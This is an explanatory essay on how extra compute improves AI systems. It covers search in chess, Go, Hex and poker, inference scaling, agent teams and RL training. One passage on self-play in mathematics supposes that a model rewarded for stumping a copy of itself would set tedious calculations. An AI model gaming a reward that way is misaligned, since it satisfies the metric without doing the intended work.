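### How much of the progress was hardware

In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace tried to estimate how much of the improvement in chess programs came from hardware and how much from better algorithms. The programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. The estimates of hardware's contribution were very noisy, but they were consistent with about half of that gain.

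One of Grace's calculations shows the noise. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved its programs to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by an average of 120 points. Judging from another list, Grace attributed 30 to 60 points to each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 to the operating system, which left between 0 and 30 for the doubling of speed. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points per doubling of speed. If the true figure was about 50 and speed doubled every two years, hardware contributed 25 points a year, or half of the total.

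The evidence for software is more direct. On equivalent hardware, version 4.1 of the chess program Rybka was rated about 200 points higher than version 1.1, the best program of 2006, a gain equal to about four doublings of speed. Grace found a similar split in Go, where programs had improved by about one stone (one step of handicap) a year and each doubling of hardware added about 100 points, with diminishing returns. Across the six areas she examined, which included factoring and optimization, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

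"Half" is a fair summary of chess, but not a general law. Hardware and software multiply each other's effects. A faster computer helps more if the program prunes well, and a good evaluation function makes deep search more useful, so the split depends on the program and the machine. Deep Blue, for instance, searched an average of 12 plies ahead in three minutes, which no computer of 1997 could have done without alpha-beta pruning.

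### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, which replaced the hand-built evaluation function with a neural network that learned Go from only the rules. For any position, the network estimates who will win and gives each possible move a probability. A tree search uses those estimates to decide which continuations to explore, 1,600 per move during training. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice of move and the winner of the game. The next search starts from the improved network, and the cycle repeats. Search therefore finds a better move now and makes the network more likely to suggest such a move later without search.

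*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes training the largest version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. With five seconds of search per move, it reached a rating of 5,185, which *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best humans. Without search, the same network simply played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. On the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. The gap understates what search contributed, because the network had also learned its moves from searches during training.

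Better methods also mattered a great deal. After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It used 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older version used 48. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points to the program's rating. Three years later, the open-source program KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, the researcher Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

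### Trading training for search in Hex

AlphaGo Zero showed that search can greatly improve the play of a trained network, but not how much extra training would have produced the same gain. Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple, and an experimenter can make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

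Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the networks' width, depth and length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots, which he then played against each other. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it each snapshot fell. The training took only about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

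Each network improved along an S-shaped curve and levelled off. Taking the best result at every level of compute gives a frontier that is flat at first, then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and finally stops at perfect play. On the rising part, a network's rating is approximately

$$510\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400,$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP and $n$ is the width of the board. Every tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, to about $10^{16}$ FLOP on the 9×9 board. Jones had wondered whether there would be sudden jumps, as if a network had hit on some key insight, but the curves were smooth. They were also predictable, and fits to the small boards gave good forecasts for the larger ones.

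Whether these returns are poor depends on the scale. A rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so gaining 500 points per tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 18. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Neumann and Gros found the same kind of curve in Connect Four and Pentago, and pointed out that it is a power law in playing strength. Rating points grow logarithmically with compute, but the odds grow slightly faster than linearly, at least until the player has no mistakes left to correct.

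To compare training with search, Jones took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board and had each one search between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a network needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, until there was no search left to remove. For example, a network that needed to examine 150 positions per move could play as well with 10 after ten times the training.

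Jones was surprised that search could so easily substitute for training, since he had thought search needed much less compute. His explanation was that search only has to improve the current move, while training has to improve play across all positions. Whether it is better to put extra compute into training or search depends on how often the network will play. As search increased, each snapshot's rating rose along its own S-shaped curve, so beyond some point a bigger tree helped very little.

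Ord uses this result in his case against RL training. Citing Jones and a later study of several kinds of AI system, he assumes that matching a hundredfold increase in training requires roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute. RL training needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so he concludes that matching one generation of GPT models would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. At Jones's own rate, two tenfold increases in training replace $15^2$, or 225, times as much search, and squaring that gives an increase of about 50,000 times in RL compute. This is still far more than anyone can afford on top of present budgets, but the 20-fold difference between the two estimates shows how imprecise the conversion is, and a rate measured in Hex may not apply to language models.

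### Search with hidden cards

Poker was harder for search than chess because a player can't see the opponent's cards. The best move in chess depends only on the current position, but whether a poker bet works as a bluff depends on how the same player would have bet with other cards. A poker program therefore can't solve the rest of a hand in isolation.

Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, describes the early years as a race to build bigger models. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, he recalls that his team's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals in 2015. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Its successor, Libratus, beat four top professionals by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands in January 2017, according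 to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

Libratus worked out a rough strategy for the whole game in advance. When a hand reached its later rounds, the program built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solved it during play, making sure the solution fitted the overall strategy. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, found that repeating this as the hand went on made a strategy far less exploitable, meaning that a perfect opponent could win much less from it. The 24-point swing between the two matches was not all due to search, since other parts of Libratus also used new algorithms.

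Better search then made the hardware much less important. Training Libratus had taken about three million core-hours. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, showed that Pluribus was stronger than top professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus cost less than 150 dollars to train in 2019 and ran on 28 processor cores.

### What language models lack

In February 2023, Brown said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* that the search methods for poker and Go were all fairly specific to their games, and that a truly general way to use extra compute at inference time would "unlock a lot of potential". Reasoning models later provided one. The lesson from games that search needs a decent network to start from seems to apply directly to these models. On the Latent Space podcast *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that a pigeon won't get better at chess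 by thinking for a thousand years, and that the approach behind reasoning models would likewise have gained almost nothing with GPT-2.

Games have other advantages for search that many real-world tasks lack. A Go program can compute the exact position that follows each move, so it can look 20 moves ahead without any error about the board. An AI agent planning a laboratory experiment or a negotiation has to predict what will happen next, and its predictions get worse the further ahead it looks. A finished game also has a definite winner, so the program's reward is automatic and always correct, whereas the reward for an essay or a business plan has to come from a fallible judge.

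Self-play also keeps training at the right difficulty. A program playing against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, even as it improves, so it wins close to half of its games and always has something to learn from. Developers training language models with RL have to keep finding problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, whereas AlphaGo Zero could produce 29 million suitable games by playing itself.

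Brown also said on the podcast that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is the goal in chess or Go. Mathematics has no such opponent, and although a model could set problems for a copy of itself, if it were rewarded for stumping the copy, it could do so with tedious calculations that teach nobody anything. So even formal mathematics, where proof-checking software supplies exact rules and a reliable verdict, needs someone or something to decide which problems are worth solving.

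## Experiments with longer reasoning, more attempts and more agents

A Go program uses extra compute to search a bigger tree. With a language model, a user can use it for longer reasoning, repeated attempts at the same problem, or many copies of the model working together. Researchers have measured all three, and the returns differ a lot from task to task.

### Longer reasoning

The best-known result is the inference half of OpenAI's o1 chart, in which a hundred times as much compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found nearly the same slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He uses a rise from 20% to 80% per hundredfold increase in compute as a rule of thumb for benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning, but notes that some combinations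 of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

A straight line from 20% to 80% has to bend before it reaches 100%, and Ord takes it to be the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. If the curve has the usual logistic form, odds are a more natural scale than percentages. The odds of a right answer rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \propto C^{0.6},$$

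where $p$ is the score and $C$ is the inference compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the odds by four, and another hundredfold would take the score from 80% to about 98%. The few points on the published chart can't distinguish this curve from one that flattens at 90%, so the rule is only safe in the range where people have measured it.

Longer answers also explain most of the improvement from ordinary language models to reasoning models. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, its likely base model. The two performed similarly at equal length, but Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, which accounted for most of its lead. RL training made these longer chains useful with perhaps 1% more training compute, but using them makes each answer about 30 times as expensive.

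### Where the gains run out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run one of the broadest experiments with longer reasoning and repeated attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models from May 2025 to March 2026 far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. When a run became too long for the model to process at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any was right.

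The table shows how much scores rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the largest that AISI tried. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens so that the gains can be compared.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | AISI's budget | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
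| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench results look flat because AISI raised the token budget by a factor of only 1.4. All six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because AISI used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

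None of these slopes is close to the 30 points per tenfold increase in Ord's rule. Part of the reason may be that Ord's rule covers the steep middle of a curve, while AISI started from budgets at which models could already solve many of the problems. Averaging over several models also lowers the slope when some have levelled off and others are still improving.

HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model advising a patient can't check its advice this way. McFadyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the automated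 grader may have been unable to recognize better answers.

Newer models have tended to level off at larger budgets than older ones. In an earlier post on cyberattack tests, AISI wrote that until recently a bigger budget rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off sooner than their successors.

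In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) proposes that reasoning models differ in whether they keep improving when given more tokens per problem than they had in training. Early models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably stopped improving at about their training budget, so a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per problem would have done no better with a million. Some newer models seem to keep improving well past their training budget. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation and thinks developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily test the idea because developers don't publish how much compute they use per training problem. If it is right, a plateau in one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will plateau.

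Longer reasoning can also make answers worse, an effect researchers call inverse scaling. McFadyen and colleagues cite work by Gema and colleagues (2025), who designed tasks to provoke it. Some tasks added irrelevant numbers to a trivial counting question, and Claude models became more distracted by the numbers as they reasoned for longer. Because the tasks were designed to provoke the effect, they show that it exists but not that it is common. AISI's main results could not have revealed it, since a run kept its credit for a right answer even if the model later submitted a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, the last answer was as good as the best one.

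### Tokens compared with human time

Ord asks whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the working time. AISI's data give a partial answer. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyberattack tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any model, and compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. Tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that would take a human ten times as long took about five to ten times as many tokens.

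The relationship appears steeper in AISI's round numbers. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, a one-hour task at millions and a week of work at billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, but the token count may rise a thousandfold. The fitted curve is probably the better guide between tasks that AISI measured, and the round numbers are better read as orders of magnitude.

The cheapest success shows what a task can take, which may be much less than an agent needs to succeed reliably. For that, AISI estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate on its cyberattack tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models of mid-2026 from about 2 hours to about 14. Twenty times the tokens therefore bought seven times the length, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.65:

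$$\frac{\log 7}{\log 20} \approx 0.65.$$

The scale measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, so a skilled person with ten times as long can do a task ten times as long. At this exponent, an agent with ten times the tokens can do a task about 4.5 times as long, and doubling the task length takes about three times the tokens. These agents therefore scaled worse than people, but much better than the slow rise in benchmark scores would suggest. The estimate is based on two token budgets and one kind of work.

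Some tasks also require a minimum number of tokens. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens would have concluded that the models couldn't do it. The measured pace of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

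### Repeated attempts

*Large Language Monkeys*, the 2024 study behind the power law for repeated sampling, also showed how much weak models could gain from many attempts. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug, it fixed 56% at least once, while the best systems of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The DeepSeek model gained about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts, and these gains were usable because software tests could identify a working fix.

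Mathematics word problems had no such tests. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, the models produced at least one right answer to more than 95% of them. Voting and learned scoring rules stopped improving after several hundred attempts and failed to identify some of those right answers.

McFadyen and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with newer models. In one version, software reported to the model whether each submitted answer was right. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. They also compared one long run with ten independent runs that split the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded.

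| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | One long run | Any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
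| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain. A model tends to stick with an expert-level answer it cannot check, but will try something else if told the answer is wrong. The scores in the column without feedback are still higher than a real user could expect, because the researchers gave credit for the best submission, which a user would have to identify.

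The simple formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but within a single run they clearly aren't. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, models made 90% of their gains within three or four submissions. Without feedback, more than nine in ten runs on those benchmarks ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, so allowing as many as 999 submissions makes little difference.

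Fresh runs avoid this problem but leave fewer tokens for each attempt. When the chance of success is small, ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each beat one long run only if each short run has more than a tenth of the long run's chance. Most questions on Humanity's Last Exam need little work, and ten short runs did much better on it. On FrontierMath the difference was about a third of one problem, and ten short runs did better only when the total budget was near 10 million tokens.

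HealthBench shows why coverage can mislead. For this comparison, the researchers counted any answer above the median score as a success, and ten tries give a model ten chances to succeed. But a patient who receives ten answers without knowing which is best gains little from them.

Extra runs also helped newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run. With six models and 12 problems, this is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a model that can detect a dead end and start again within one run has less to gain from extra runs.

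### Teams of agents

Agents that work together can divide up a task and check each other's results, which independent attempts can't do, but they also have to use tokens on messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, examined when this exchange is worth the extra tokens. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure with the same tools and instructions, and gave teams and single agents the same total compute. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated as equals, some did both, and in others the agents worked alone until the end.

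On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning game in which the agent crafts objects from materials, agents working separately lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%, a relative loss of 70%. On the other four benchmarks, the average effect of each team structure ranged from a 35% loss to a 9% gain.

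Records of individual runs help explain the difference. For a financial question, one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. To craft a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither task needed a separate agent, and used up its tokens on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since there was less room for improvement and the messages used just as many tokens.

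Kim and colleagues then varied the number of agents from one to nine. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, were best with seven agents and got worse with nine. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams with a coordinator gained little beyond five. Communication seems to be the main reason. The number of turns that a team took grew roughly as

$$(n+0.5)^{1.7},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, so doubling a large team more than tripled the turns. With a fixed budget, each agent soon had too few tokens left to think.

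That budget averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, about one two-thousandth of what AISI allowed a single agent on FrontierMath. The study shows convincingly that splitting a small budget among many agents can be wasteful, but it provides much less evidence about giving each agent a large budget. Its agents were also 2025 models that had been trained to reason alone. The tasks did not involve a human user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested teams on tasks that did, and concluded that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design.

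The best evidence on larger teams comes from Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the report shows the biggest improvement between one agent and ten, with much smaller gains after that. When given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents in this experiment mostly made the work faster.

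Economists describe such speedups with a parameter $\lambda$, where $n$ workers make progress $n^{\lambda}$ times as fast as one. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of workers doubles the speed. Ord estimates $\lambda$ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. A hundred agents would then work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, but use 4 to 10 times as much total compute to finish the same job.

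Naam draws a stronger conclusion from the team experiments he collects. He thinks that more agents solve many problems faster but don't make much harder problems solvable, with logarithmic returns or worse. He also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1, near the bottom of his ladder. This comparison was not controlled, though, and a shortage of computers to run experiments could produce the same numbers however good the agents were.

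In September 2026, however, according to Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley reported that teams outscored single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team ever finished. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress. If this holds on more than a few tasks, extra agents can add ability as well as speed.

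### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger team of agents to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof so that the proof assistant Lean could verify it.

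The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem and sent each other 2.7 million messages, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents. AISI allowed somewhat fewer tokens, 10 million, for a whole run on FrontierMath, so the effort combined long reasoning with a very large team. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

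One success by a team of 10,000 agents doesn't show that 100 agents would have failed. Suppose the agents had worked independently and each had a one in ten chance of finding the proof. Then 22 agents would have had a 90% chance of success, and OpenAI used about 450 times that number. If each agent had a one in a thousand chance, it would have taken about 2,300 agents to reach 90%. A team of 10,000 is almost certain to succeed in both cases, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. To measure how much extra agents help, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to smaller teams of the same model and record how often they solved it and how long they took.

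Several other things changed during the run, and any of them might have mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI first set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, they switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model. They also used OpenAI's coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

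Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave less than 10% of the credit to the multi-agent method and most of it to the underlying model. According to Understanding AI, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't run the comparison because it would cost so much.

If team size affected only speed, Ord's range for $\lambda$ suggests that a smaller team of 1,000 agents would have needed 3.2 to 5 times as long, or roughly 12 to 18 days, and would have used a third to a half of the compute. This is only an illustration, since Ord's estimate is for a weaker model. Waiting two more weeks would hardly have mattered for a problem that had been open for decades, but it might matter to a company racing to finish its next AI model.

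### The falling price of a fixed capability

Every method in this section makes each answer more expensive, and Ord argues that this burden will grow as developers rely more on inference. Epoch AI replies that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly after someone first reaches it. In its FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million output tokens where o4-mini had needed 43 million eight months earlier. But the total cost fell only about threefold, so each of the newer model's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much:

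$$\frac{43}{5} = 8.6, \qquad \frac{8.6}{3} \approx 2.9.$$

A threefold fall in cost over eight months is about a fivefold fall per year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate of five to ten times a year. At those rates, costs fall a hundredfold in two to three years. So if raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a hundred times as much compute today, the higher score should cost about as much in two to three years as the lower one does now.

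Several changes together lower the price. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which makes each token cheaper. They write better software for running models and buy chips that deliver more computation per dollar. They also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Only part of the price drop comes from better hardware and the rest comes from algorithmic progress, so falling prices are poor evidence that computing power alone is overcoming the algorithmic limits.

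AISI's experiment showed less dramatic efficiency gains. Newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, but McFadyen and colleagues found no significant change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models scored higher mainly because they solved harder problems and solved them more consistently. The two FrontierMath results are compatible. Epoch AI measured the tokens needed to reach a fixed score, whereas AISI measured the tokens used per task each model solved, which for newer models included harder problems that need more work.

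Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in prices might slow or be smaller than it appears. A model below a certain size probably can't be a capable general agent, however well it is trained to imitate a larger one. Small models trained this way tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of doing practical work.

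Falling prices also help less if people always want the best results available. Ord argues, in a post introduced in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that the cost of running AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Epoch AI objects that he looked only at models that were the best available at release, and so missed how much cheaper the same tasks became later. Both can be right. If each year's hardest tasks need ten times as much computation as last year's, the cost of working at the frontier stays the same when prices fall tenfold a year, but doubles every year when they fall fivefold.

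## Experiments with more reinforcement learning

Developers pay for RL training only once per model, so growing budgets could make models much more capable if extra RL training kept producing gains. But if Ord was right in October 2025 that one GPT generation's worth of improvement takes a millionfold increase in RL compute, extra RL training yields very little improvement for the compute it uses.

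### How Ord reached a million

Ord chained together several exchange rates, and each one needs an assumption.

| Step | Ord's figure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare RL training with inference | 10,000 times the RL compute matches 100 times the inference compute | Both axes of the o1 chart cover a factor of 100, and the AIME is typical |
| Measure a GPT generation | 100 times the pre-training compute | The jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 are a fair unit |
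| Compare training with inference | 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the training compute | A rate from Hex and a few other systems holds for language models |
| Combine the rates | 1,000,000 times the RL compute | Rates measured on different tasks can be multiplied together |

The first rate comes from OpenAI's o1 chart, where the slope for RL training is about half the slope for inference. If the RL results follow a straight line, a gain of 60 points requires about 4,300 times as much compute. If they follow a logistic curve, going from 20% to 80% requires about 11,000 times as much. Ord's estimate of 10,000 times is a fair round number if he read the axes correctly.

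He also checked it against later models. A chart from OpenAI's o3 launch video shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, compared with 16.5 for o1. The presenters didn't explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI reasoned that it probably shows RL compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute could hardly have scored 25%.

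By Ord's rule, ten times as much RL training should help about as much as using three times as many tokens. The comparison between o1 and o3 fits this rule, since o1 needed about three times as many tokens to do equally well. On two other benchmarks, o3 also needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. But Ord had no separate figure for GPT-5's RL training. He took the pattern as a sign of another tenfold increase, so the GPT-5 comparison can't also confirm the rule.

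The later steps are shakier. Suppose RL training needs $r$ times as many orders of magnitude as inference. One GPT generation, which Ord equates with 1,000 times the inference compute, then takes

$$10^{3r}$$

times the RL compute. With $r=2$ this is a million, with $r=1.5$ it is about 32,000, and with $r=1$ it is 1,000. Because $r$ is in the exponent, a modest error in reading two slopes off an image changes the answer enormously. There is also a mismatch in what the rates measure. A new GPT generation was better at almost everything, whereas the rate for RL training comes mainly from one mathematics exam.

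Ord has an independent reason to expect poor returns. In pre-training, a model gets a correction at every token, but in RL training it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single mark of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL training provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his estimate, this improved models as much as a whole GPT generation would. Another millionfold increase, however, would multiply the total cost by a million. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its model Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so it would have to replace each chip with five data centers of 200,000 chips each. Ord calculates that the training run would then use five years of the world's electricity.

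### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence was too limited to support a figure like 10,000. The o1 chart has only a few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The o3 chart partly addresses this objection because it covers a much wider range, but it comes from the same company and uses the same kind of exam.

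Epoch AI's other objection matters more. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was such a small part of the cost. Methods have probably improved a lot since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks. In the experiment that Epoch AI cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's. If frontier developers have doubled their slope too, $r$ falls from 2 to 1 and Ord's factor of a million falls to a thousand. That is no longer absurd, though it would still take five years of fourfold annual growth.

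Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task at all, increasing inference compute often helps more than increasing RL compute by the same factor. It adds that RL training also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's tasks. Ord's exchange rates can't measure that gain, because no amount of inference compute would match it.

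### Curves with a ceiling

The comparison with DeepSeek's method comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL training, mostly with mathematics problems. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

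Here $R$ is the model's average score after $C$ units of RL compute, and $R_0$ is its score at the start. $A$ is the asymptote. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Two training methods can have the same $A$ and approach it at very different speeds.

Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and it closely predicted the later scores. The fitted asymptote $A$ was 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A larger model, trained for 45,000 GPU-hours, also stayed on the curve fitted to its first 16,000. Three repeat runs of a shorter experiment put the margin of error for $A$ at about two points.

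A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same first half of the long run, it greatly overestimated further progress, predicting that the model would eventually score 100%. When the researchers left out more of the early results, the prediction fell to 74%.

Doubling compute is a small test compared with the six orders of magnitude in Ord's argument. But the fitted curve shows how quickly a single run can use up its potential. Well past the midpoint, the remaining gap is approximately

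$$A-R \approx (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^B.$$

With the fitted value $B = 1.7$, each doubling of compute removes about two thirds of the remaining gap, and a tenfold increase removes 98% of it. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only 13 times as much compute, and after that, faster growth in computing power hardly helps.

The o3 chart, however, shows fairly steady gains over a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's curve combines results from two models, and the company probably changed other things between them, whereas Khatri's formula describes one model trained on one set of problems. As in Jones's Hex experiment, larger networks can keep the best score rising after smaller ones have levelled off. Whether RL training can keep improving models then depends on what raises the asymptote.

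| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Much larger model | Much higher asymptote; beat the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Higher asymptote, slower start |
| More attempts in each training step | Higher asymptote, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Asymptote rose from 52% to 61% in an early test, but barely changed in the final method |
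| A different formula for updating the model | Higher asymptote in early tests, mostly faster training in the final method |
| Dropping problems once the model solves 90% of attempts | Higher asymptote in an early test |
| Less idle time for the chips | Nearly the same asymptote, reached much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the rewards | Little change |

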